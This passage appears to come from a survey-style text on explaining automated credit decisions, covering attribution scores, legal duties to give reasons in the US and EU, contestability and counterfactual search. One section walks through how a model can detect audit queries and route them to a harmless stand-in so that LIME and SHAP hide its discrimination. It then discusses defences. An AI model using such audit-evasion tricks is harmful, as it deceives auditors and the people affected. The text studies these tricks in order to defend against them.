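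The opposite view starts from the program rather than the data. Janzing and colleagues argue that a feature is a number entered into a program, which implies that $x_2$ deserves its score, since changing that number alone changes the output. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom, if an input and its reference differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The model returns 1 for (5, 4) and 5 for (5, 0), so $x_2$ must also receive credit under this axiom when (5, 0) is the reference. Haufe and colleagues call such axioms meaningful sanity checks but deny that they define a correct explanation.

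An engineer responsible for the two sensors would agree with the axiom. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output jumps from 1 to 5, yet a score of zero for $x_2$ would suggest that the sensor was dispensable.

Haufe and colleagues' requirement is also awkward for features that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither feature is associated with the label on its own, so under a strict reading both must score zero, even though together they determine the label. Neither is a suppressor by Haufe and colleagues' definition, since a suppressor must be linked to an informative feature. The requirement therefore must be extended to groups of features before it can serve as a general test.

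Some researchers have still built methods and benchmarks around it. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) provides artificial images in which the location of small block shapes gives the right answer, and treats credit for pure suppressors as undesirable. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose PatternLocal, which starts from a local linear fit such as LIME's. It replaces the fitted weights, which describe how the model combines the features, with numbers that describe how the features vary with the output. In the sensor example, $x_1$ rises by 1 on average when the output rises by 1, and $x_2$ doesn't change, so the linear version of this idea turns the weights of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0.

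Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on the XAI-TRIS images after extensive tuning. It succeeded by the benchmark's own definition of a right answer, but that wouldn't help the engineer with the broken sensor. Someone with access to the data can get both kinds of information by reporting each feature's attribution score next to its association with the label. If $x_2$ has a score of −4 and an association of zero, it is either a suppressor or one half of an interaction, and looking at how the score varies with the other features can help to tell which.

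## Giving a person reasons for a decision

A bank that has checked its attribution scores still has to decide what to tell the applicant it turned down. It could tell her that her two missed payments lowered her score by 80 points. This explains the drop, but not why missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan. It also doesn't help her much if she thinks the bank made a mistake.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between justification, recourse and contestability. Justification concerns whether an institution should be using the model at all. The answer depends on how reliable and fair the model is across everyone it might be applied to, and the institution and its developers have to supply the evidence. Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time, and it assumes that the refusal was sound. Contestability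 concerns the past decision. Huang and Grote define it as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the institution revoke the decision. The person has to find the error herself, and the institution may prefer that she doesn't, because a mistake could damage trust in it or cost it money.

To justify its use of missed payments, the bank would need evidence that people who miss payments default more often, by enough to warrant 40 points each. To contest the refusal, the applicant might need the payment record, in case it belongs to someone with the same name. The score of −80 includes neither the evidence nor the record, though she can learn from it which record to ask for.

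Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They require only the first for contestability. Many claims that explanations do or don't "enable contestation" depend on which standard the writer uses.

### From scores to stated reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders in the United States to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough, according to the text of the regulation on BankersOnline, a site for bank staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible for the regulation, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

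The bank can start by discarding the positive scores and ranking the negative ones by size. The ranking depends on which group the applicant is compared with. Under the commentary, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose the averages for all applicants are close to those of the reference applicant with 580 points, and the averages for people who only just passed match those of the borderline applicant with 500.

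| Comparison group | First reason | Second reason | Third reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Missed payments (−80) | Income (−60) | Debt (−45) |
| Applicants who only just passed | Debt (−45) | Missed payments (−40) | Income (−20) |

If the bank states two reasons, the first notice omits debt and the second omits income. Both notices follow an approved method, and the commentary does not require the bank to tell her which group it used for comparison. The group that only just passed seems the better choice for someone who wants to know why she failed, because the average of all applicants includes people far above the threshold. The notice should name whichever group the bank used.

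For an additive model, SHAP with the marginal rule gives exactly the differences the commentary describes. A neural network or tree ensemble has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to rely on a clause that allows any method with "substantially similar" results. The commentary doesn't define the phrase, and different attribution methods can give very different results for these models.

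The commentary settles some of the choices researchers dispute. Stated reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. The conditional rule can give credit to a column that is not an input to the model, as it did with body mass index, so a lender that used it could name a factor it had not scored. The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. A lender therefore cannot leave a suppressor off the list on the grounds that it has no association with default.

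The reasons must also explain the right output, which is the lender's decision. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason, whatever the scoring model's attributions are. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A list of the factors that lowered her score at a credit bureau doesn't satisfy the duty either, because it explains the bureau's score and not the lender's decision.

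Grouping related columns can keep an important reason from being overlooked. Suppose the bank records missed payments in four overlapping columns, with scores of −22, −20, −20 and −18. Each column ranks below income (−60) and debt (−45), but together they total −80, the largest loss. Grouping can also hide a reason. If income instead scores +20 and debt −45, a group that combines them as "finances" scores −25, and the applicant never learns that her debt counted against her. It makes sense to group columns that measure the same thing and to fix the groups in advance.

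The bank then has to put the reasons into words. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, which is safe for the lender but leaves the applicant guessing. But a negative score for income doesn't always mean that the applicant's income was too low. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that very high incomes can go with volatile self-employment, so a model could reasonably give them a negative score. If the software translates every negative income score as "insufficient income", some rich applicants will get a false reason.

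The bank can catch this by moving the feature in the direction the wording implies and checking that the output improves. It should also check what the column contains, since "recent missed payments" is wrong if the column goes back six years. It can also print the recorded value next to the reason ("missed payments on file: 2"), which takes no extra modelling and gives the applicant a figure she can verify.

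### What the law requires

The CFPB issued circulars stating that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew them in May 2025, but lenders still have this duty because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time the CFPB has taken the position that the Act does not authorise such liability.

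The Federal Reserve (1999), which wrote Regulation B at the time, expected notices of a lender's reasons to help some people fix their credit problems and perhaps to help detect discrimination. But if a notice names an applicant's postcode, and postcode closely follows ethnicity, Regulation B no longer supports a claim based only on the unequal effect of using postcode. She would need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of her ethnicity, or a claim under some other law.

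In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a formula or a description of every step of the algorithm is not. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

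Some national courts had required less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites Dutch and Austrian rulings that required a company to disclose only the weights its model uses across all cases. From such weights, the loan applicant could learn that each missed payment lowers the score by 40 points, but not how the bank had used her own record.

The new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask for a review. Górski notes that "involves" covers more cases than the GDPR's wording, which is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court of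 Justice had already interpreted "decision" in the GDPR broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which an agency's credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. It remains important for other decisions, such as hiring.

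In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement doesn't obviously delay the right to an explanation. But Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, and an employer could argue that the right has to wait until the rules for that category apply. If Górski is right, this question hardly matters for credit decisions.

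### Górski's case for justifiable AI

Górski thinks attribution scores are the wrong thing to give a consumer, even when they are accurate. He draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. The parties to a case expect the judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not a record of which neurons fired while she was deciding. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski wants a bank that relies on a credit score to meet a similar standard. He calls this justifiable AI.

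Justification in this sense concerns one decision, unlike Huang and Grote's, which concerns the use of the model as a whole. It fits the directive's wording well, since explaining the decision's "significance" requires more than a list of weights.

A good argument for refusing a loan may have little to do with why the bank refused it. Suppose the bank writes that responsible lenders keep debt below half of income and that the applicant's debt is 78% of hers. This sounds more convincing than "−45 for debt", but the loan model doesn't use the ratio, and someone with the same ratio and a much higher income could get the loan. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the output of attribution methods. He acknowledges that the model might present false information as fact, and proposes supporting it with a layer of logical rules. A fluent draft makes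 it harder to notice that the argument differs from the actual reasons if nobody compares it with the attribution scores. The justification should accompany an accurate list of factors, and under the American rules it couldn't replace that list.

### Whether reasons expose mistakes

Selbst and Barocas's *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) is the best-known account of how explanations help people challenge a model. As Freiesleben and colleagues summarise it, a person compares the explanation with her own intuitions. For example, if LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances of approval, she has reason to suspect that something is wrong.

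Freiesleben and colleagues accept that something is wrong in such a case, but deny that it has to be the decision about her. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of repayment among people with features $x$. A bank with a threshold of $\tau$ should approve an applicant if $p(x) > \tau$. In practice it uses a model's estimate of this probability and the features it has on file. The decision about her is a mistake if it differs from the one the bank would make using the true probability and her true features.

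They prove their point with an artificial example that has one feature, $x$, between 0 and 1. The true probability equals $x$, and the threshold is 0.5. The model estimates the probability as $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and as $2 - 2x$ otherwise.

| $x$ | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
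| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

An applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved her at 0.26. She objects that such similar people should get the same decision. She's right, but both should be refused, so the mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26.

At 0.60, LIME correctly shows that raising $x$ lowers the model's estimate, although the true probability rises. The model's estimates are therefore wrong, but every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is right. The bank approved this applicant, so she has nothing to contest, but a refusal can also be right when the slope is wrong. This would happen if a model estimated the probability as $0.4 - x$ around 0.20.

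The inference from LIME also needs a good local fit. Freiesleben and colleagues require the fit's mean squared error to be smaller than the variance of the feature's contribution to the fit. With a slope of −2 and values of $x$ spread evenly within 0.1 of the applicant's value, that variance is about 0.013. If the error is larger, the wrong slope might come from LIME rather than the model.

Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, looks for a rule that practically guarantees the same decision for inputs near the one being explained. For someone at 0.55, the rule "$x$ between 0.3 and 0.7" guarantees approval. A loan officer who knows that people below 0.5 should not get loans can tell from this rule that the model is wrong to approve someone at 0.49, but the rule doesn't show that approving the person at 0.55 is a mistake.

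Freiesleben and colleagues also found such a conflict in real data. They trained a decision tree on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. It's hard to imagine a sensible reason for this. But they had deliberately let the tree grow without limits, and it was right 68% of the time, compared with about 70% for approving everybody. The example shows how strangely a badly overfitted model can behave, but it doesn't show how often deployed credit models behave this way.

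Their proofs are sound but exclude ethical objections to a decision, and a single explanation can matter most when the objection is discrimination. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that the employer would have offered him an interview if he had been white. He can contest the decision without showing that the model misjudged his ability, because it is wrong for the decision to depend on his race.

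Stated reasons can also help people find factual errors in their records. If an applicant who has never missed a payment receives a notice that gives missed payments as the first reason, she knows that the bank's file is wrong. Huang and Grote are less hopeful that counterfactuals will reveal such errors. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would notice the error if the bank told her that she needed a ratio below some figure and her actual ratio was already below it. But the bank might tell her about some other change instead. Huang and Grote recommend simply showing people their records.

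### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that people who want a decision reversed should look for incorrect data, relevant facts that the model ignored, or disagreement between equally good models.

Disagreement between models arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. A bank could repeat the process 100 times and get 100 models with about the same accuracy that disagree about this applicant. Suppose 30 approve her and 70 refuse her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

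$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as evidence that can warrant a reversal, but the bound is weaker than it looks because it describes a model that the bank has yet to draw, and the applicant already knows that the bank's model refused her. If refusing her is correct, it is correct whatever the other 30 models predict. The disagreement is a good reason to review her case, so it meets Huang and Grote's triggering standard. To overturn the decision, she would also have to persuade the bank that a loan should not depend on a random seed. Even agreement among all 100 models wouldn't prove the decision correct, since models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

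A loan applicant can have a much stronger case when the data is incorrect. Suppose both missed payments in her file belong to someone else. Correcting this raises her score from 395 to 475, which is still too low. If her debt is also 26 rather than 35, her score is 502, and the bank should have approved her under its own rule. To find this out, she needs to see her file and test corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access and would limit it to a set of relevant inputs. The bank would struggle to reject the result without questioning its own model.

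The model may also lack a fact that would change the decision. A student whom a detector accuses of cheating might have dated drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are exact, using more features does not make decisions wrong more often on average. The proof assumes that the decision-maker sees the extra features for everyone, but people submit the evidence that favours them and withhold the rest. A bank also has no model for how much a letter from an employer should count, so someone has to read the letter and judge.

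All this costs money, and what-if access could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest is worth little without such information, and that an institution unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They interpret the GDPR as already giving people rights to these kinds of evidence.

Huang and Grote make a similar proposal, starting from the problem of discrimination. An employer's model might treat a non-white woman the same if she were white or if she were a man, but differently if she were a white man. Checking every combination of ten protected attributes takes 1,023 counterfactuals. Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose a limited number of queries themselves. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data.

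People also need to know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. He might not have realised that his condition had affected the results. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law and the model and can help people choose their queries. This would be expensive, but most applicants probably couldn't use what-if access without help.

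### Misleading explanations

A decision-maker with something to hide can often hide it by choosing which true explanation to give. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a PhD would have got him the job, without mentioning that being white would have too. With attribution, a lender could similarly keep an embarrassing factor out of first place in many of its notices by switching between the two comparison groups from one applicant to the next.

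It's also possible to build a model that deceives the method itself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods run the model on artificial inputs. They combined a discriminatory model, a harmless one and a detector that guesses whether an input is real. A lender's version would work like this:

1. A real application arrives, and the detector recognises it as real. The discriminatory model decides, using only the applicant's ethnicity.
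2. An auditor runs LIME on the decision, which produces thousands of altered applications with unlikely combinations of values.
3. The detector recognises most of these as artificial and passes them to the harmless model, which uses only income.
4. LIME fits its linear model mainly to the harmless answers and reports that income decided the case.

Slack and colleagues carried out this attack on real data, including German Credit and records of criminal defendants, and found LIME easier to fool than SHAP. The attack makes the dispute over impossible inputs matter in practice, because the marginal rule is the natural choice for stating reasons but produces the impossible combinations that make an audit detectable.

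Later defences try to remove the difference that the detector relies on. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021), generate more realistic altered inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer, in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for models that respond abnormally to such inputs. An auditor can also take a real application, change only the ethnicity and submit it as a new one. If the altered application still looks real, the discriminatory model will process it, and its decision will reveal the discrimination. This works only if the lender can't tell the auditor's queries from ordinary ones, so a special what-if website would be a poor place to run the test.

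### Effects on people's judgement

Even an honest explanation may not improve anyone's judgement. Górski reports research in which lawyers saw passages of text where LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM had marked the most relevant parts. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the markings because they are used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument.

The style of an explanation may matter less to the people who receive it than its designers hope. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed participants hypothetical decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, explained in different styles. The style affected how just the decisions seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles, which someone who gets a single refusal letter cannot do.

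In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants had to infer a person's occupation from a short biography, given a model's recommendation and an explanation that highlighted influential words. The explanations didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and obviously related to gender. They tended to follow the model when the words looked relevant, even when it made stereotyped mistakes.

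This makes it easier for an interested party to mislead people. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and showed explanations of it to people with legal training. Participants were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender and used features correlated with them instead. Those explanations matched the model's decisions closely, so comparing the two would not have revealed that the explanations were misleading.

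## Saying what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation tells the refused applicant what would have got her the loan, which the reasons in her notice don't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the model returned its output because certain features had certain values, and would have returned a different output if those values had been different and everything else the same. In their example, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and would have approved the loan at £45,000.

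The applicant scores 395 and needs 500, so she is 105 points short.

| Change | Points gained | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 26.25, to 71.25 | 105 | 500 | Approve |
| Debt falls by 35, to 0 | 105 | 500 | Approve |
| Both missed payments disappear | 80 | 475 | Refuse |
| Both missed payments disappear and income rises by 6.25 | 105 | 500 | Approve |
| Income rises by 15 and debt falls by 15 | 105 | 500 | Approve |

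Compared with the reference applicant with 580 points, missed payments have the largest attribution score (−80), but changing them alone cannot reverse the decision, whereas changing debt alone can, even though debt has the smallest score (−45).

### Contribution and the power to change a decision

A feature's attribution score in the loan model depends on the reference but not on the approval threshold. Whether changing the feature can reverse the refusal depends on its weight, how far it can move and how many points the applicant needs, regardless of the reference. The number of missed payments can't fall below 0, so she can gain at most 80 points from it. The −45 for debt covers only the fall from 35 to the reference value of 20, so she could gain more than 45 points by paying off all her debt.

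Changing a feature can reverse a decision even when that feature's attribution is 0. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 50 and two missed payments scores 410 and is refused a loan. His income equals the reference value, so its attribution is 0, but he would get the loan if his income were 82.5.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes counterfactuals as focusing on whether a feature's value is necessary for the output, while other methods tend to focus on whether it is sufficient. A value is necessary for a refusal if changing it alone could have led to an approval, and sufficient if it guarantees a refusal whatever the other features are.

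Suppose nobody who applies to the bank earns more than 60 or owes less than 21. The highest possible score with two missed payments is then 400 + 240 − 63 − 80 = 497, so two missed payments are sufficient for a refusal. They aren't necessary for this applicant's refusal, because she would score only 475 without them. If debts can instead fall to zero, her debt of 35 is necessary for her refusal. It isn't sufficient, since someone who owes 35 but earns 60 and has no missed payments scores 535.

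Counterfactuals can also supply attribution scores. One simple score is how often a feature changes across a set of counterfactuals. In the table's four successful rows, income changes three times, debt twice and missed payments once, which ranks the features differently from the original scores. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* compared scores derived from counterfactuals with those from other methods and found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

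Albini and others keep Shapley's rule and use counterfactuals as the references. With the four successful rows as references, the scores are as follows.

| Reference: income, debt, missed payments | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.25, 35, 2 | −105 | 0 | 0 | −105 |
| 45, 0, 2 | 0 | −105 | 0 | −105 |
| 51.25, 35, 0 | −25 | 0 | −80 | −105 |
| 60, 20, 2 | −60 | −45 | 0 | −105 |
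| Average | −47.5 | −37.5 | −20 | −105 |

The averages add up to the 105 points she needs, and missed payments come last. But the averages alone don't show that clearing the debt would be enough. They also depend on which counterfactuals the software happened to find.

Fernández-Loría and others go further and argue that importance weights are often the wrong way to explain a decision, because a feature can weigh heavily in the model's score without affecting the institution's decision. They instead look for a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them are changed, but not when any are left out. If "change" means resetting a feature to the first reference applicant's value, any two of the three features form such a set. If it means moving the feature as far as possible, debt forms such a set by itself. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations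 for Generative AI System Behavior*, adopt Fernández-Loría and others' view that the right replacement value depends on the context.

Their case is strong when someone wants to know how to get a different decision. It is weaker for a notice under Regulation B, which has to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A notice that listed only single changes that would have changed the decision would leave out missed payments, which lowered this applicant's score the most.

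### What scores reveal about nearby inputs

In the loan model, a reader who knows both applicants' incomes can divide the income score of −60 by the income difference of −15 to find that each extra unit of income adds 4 points. This works because the weights are the same for every applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that for other models, inferring behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

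The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. A model whose only feature is income is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose half the population has an income of 30 and half has 60, and we want to explain the model's output of 500 at an income of 45. We compare that output with the model's average output over the population.

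| Model | Output at 30 | At 40 | At 45 | At 50 | At 60 | Attribution score at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 440 | 480 | 500 | 520 | 440 | +60 |
| B | 560 | 480 | 500 | 520 | 560 | −60 |
| C | 440 | 520 | 500 | 480 | 440 | +60 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal 500 minus the average of the outputs at 30 and 60. If the outputs between these points lie on straight lines, A and B are identical from 40 to 50, but their scores have opposite signs. A and C have the same score, though a small rise in income helps under A and hurts under C.

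Suppose a user who sees a score of +60 concludes with probability $p$ that a small rise would help. The user is right with probability $p$ if the model is A and $1-p$ if it is C. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule the user follows, so their average is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

The same trick works with more features. We can alter a model far from the applicant by adding a term that depends only on income. Integrated Gradients, and SHAP with the marginal rule, then attribute the term's whole effect to income, because both methods are linear and assign zero to features that don't affect the term.

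The +60 is still correct, since the output is 60 points above the average. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and a bank may know enough about its model to rule out the worst cases. For example, if the bank had built the model so that a higher income never lowers the score, C would be impossible.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scores for groups of features, has its own impossibility result. It finds that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that this is more surprising than failure on complicated ones. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not clearly suggesting an alternative. This seems unfair, because they recommend querying the model directly. A user who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help can run the model at 46, where A returns 504 and C returns 496. Bilodeau and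 colleagues conclude that repeated model evaluations can outperform many complex attribution methods once the user has defined the task.

Scores designed to point towards a better outcome also can't always be stable. Suppose a lender accepts incomes of up to 20 under a subsidised scheme and incomes of at least 60 under its ordinary one. The nearest approved income is lower for someone who earns 39 but higher for someone who earns 41. A score whose sign showed the direction of the nearest approved income would have to change sign between these two applicants, although they are almost identical.

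Direct querying takes many more runs when several features can change together. Trying every combination of ten values per feature takes 1,000 runs for the loan model's three features and 100 trillion for 14 features. A practical method has to search more selectively.

### Searching for a nearby input

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a trade-off between reaching a target output $y'$ and staying close to the original input $x$:

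$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and $d$ measures the distance from the original input. The trained model stays fixed, and the search adjusts the input much as training adjusts the weights. $\lambda$ sets how much a miss matters. If only the applicant's income can change and the distance is the rise divided by 10, the best compromise at $\lambda = 0.001$ leaves the output 12.5 points below the threshold. At 0.01 the output is 1.25 points below, and at 0.1 it is 0.125 below. Wachter and colleagues keep increasing $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. They also start from several random inputs, because a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

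The answer depends largely on how distance is measured. For the loan applicant, minimising the sum of squared changes means raising her income by 0.26, reducing her debt by 0.19 and reducing her missed payments from 2 to −0.58. This measure counts one missed payment as the same distance as a thousand pounds of income, but the missed payment changes her score by ten times as many points. The search therefore gets nearly all the points she needs by reducing missed payments, and takes them below zero.

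Wachter and colleagues found similar nonsense in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one black student, three versions of the search gave these answers:

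| Search | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared distance | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared distance, race limited to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Weighted absolute distance, race limited to 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The last row uses the distance that they recommend as a first choice. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of people's values from the median:

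$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The distance gives less weight to a change in a feature that varies a lot in the population. It also favours sparse answers, which change few features and are easier to understand. With squared changes, each further step in the same feature adds more to the distance than the last, so spreading the change over several features keeps the total smaller. With absolute changes, every step in a feature adds the same amount, so in a linear model the search changes the feature that shifts the prediction most for a given increase in distance, until that feature reaches a limit.

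Suppose the MADs in the loan data are 15 for income, 10 for debt and 1 for missed payments. Moving each feature by one MAD gains 60, 30 and 40 points respectively, so the nearest counterfactual raises income by 26.25. If the MAD for income is 5 instead, one MAD of income gains only 20 points. The nearest counterfactual now removes both missed payments and reduces debt by 8.33, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. In many real populations, more than half the people have no missed payments, which makes the MAD for that feature zero. The formula then divides by zero unless the software substitutes another number.

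The law-school result also shows that the network's prediction depends on race, which could be evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues warn that counterfactuals that leave race unchanged don't prove that the prediction is independent of race. The recommended search never suggested changing a white student's race, although the same network made all the predictions.

A counterfactual can be close to the original and still describe something that couldn't exist. Researchers already knew that almost invisible changes to a photograph can make a classifier choose a completely different class. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding such changes is the same kind of search as finding a counterfactual. They think the changes work because the altered images are slightly outside the range of real ones, and they don't consider counterfactuals reliable for images until researchers can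 describe that range better. For tables, limiting each column to the values in the training data helps, but it doesn't exclude impossible combinations.

One counterfactual may also be useless to the person who receives it, such as a large pay rise for someone on a fixed pension. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

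$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i), y'\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

where $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the counterfactuals. The diversity term is the determinant of a table of similarities between them. For two counterfactuals at a distance $d$ from each other, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.96 at a distance of 4, so the reward is mostly for avoiding near-duplicates. In tests on four datasets, Mothilal and colleagues reported that DiCE outperformed earlier ways of generating diverse counterfactuals.

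When the software searches for a counterfactual, it can hold features such as age fixed. Whether it should also fix missed payments depends on what the counterfactual is for. The applicant can't undo them, so they don't belong in advice about her next application. But if her file lists someone else's missed payments by mistake, a counterfactual that mentions them could prompt her to check the file. Wachter and colleagues count this kind of check among the main uses of counterfactuals. A bank that wants to support both recourse and contestability needs to run two searches that fix different features.

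### How hard the search is

Anyone can find the loan model's nearest counterfactual with a calculator. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on how quickly the computation grows for other models. In the table, "polynomial time" means that the computation grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger. No one knows a polynomial-time method that solves every case of an NP-hard or NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

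| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Linear classifier with a plausibility check | NP-complete |

A single tree is easy to search because each leaf covers a range of values for each feature. With 32 leaves, the software finds the nearest point in each leaf that leads to approval and picks the closest. In an ensemble, the decision depends on the combination of leaves that an input reaches, and 100 such trees have up to $32^{100}$ combinations. The last row of the table assumes the worst case, in which the plausibility check is itself a neural network.

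Even a nearly optimal counterfactual can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no features and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution to Wachter and colleagues' objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models. Their proofs start from the standard logic problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. A small network can check a combination, so finding an input with the desired output can be as hard as solving the logic problem. Staying close to the original input doesn't help an algorithm that fails to reach the desired output.

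Sufficiency is even harder to establish, because confirming that two missed payments guarantee a refusal requires ruling out an approval for every possible combination of the other features. Confirming a counterfactual only requires running the model on one changed input. For ReLU networks, researchers believe that finding the smallest sufficient set of features is harder than solving NP-complete problems.

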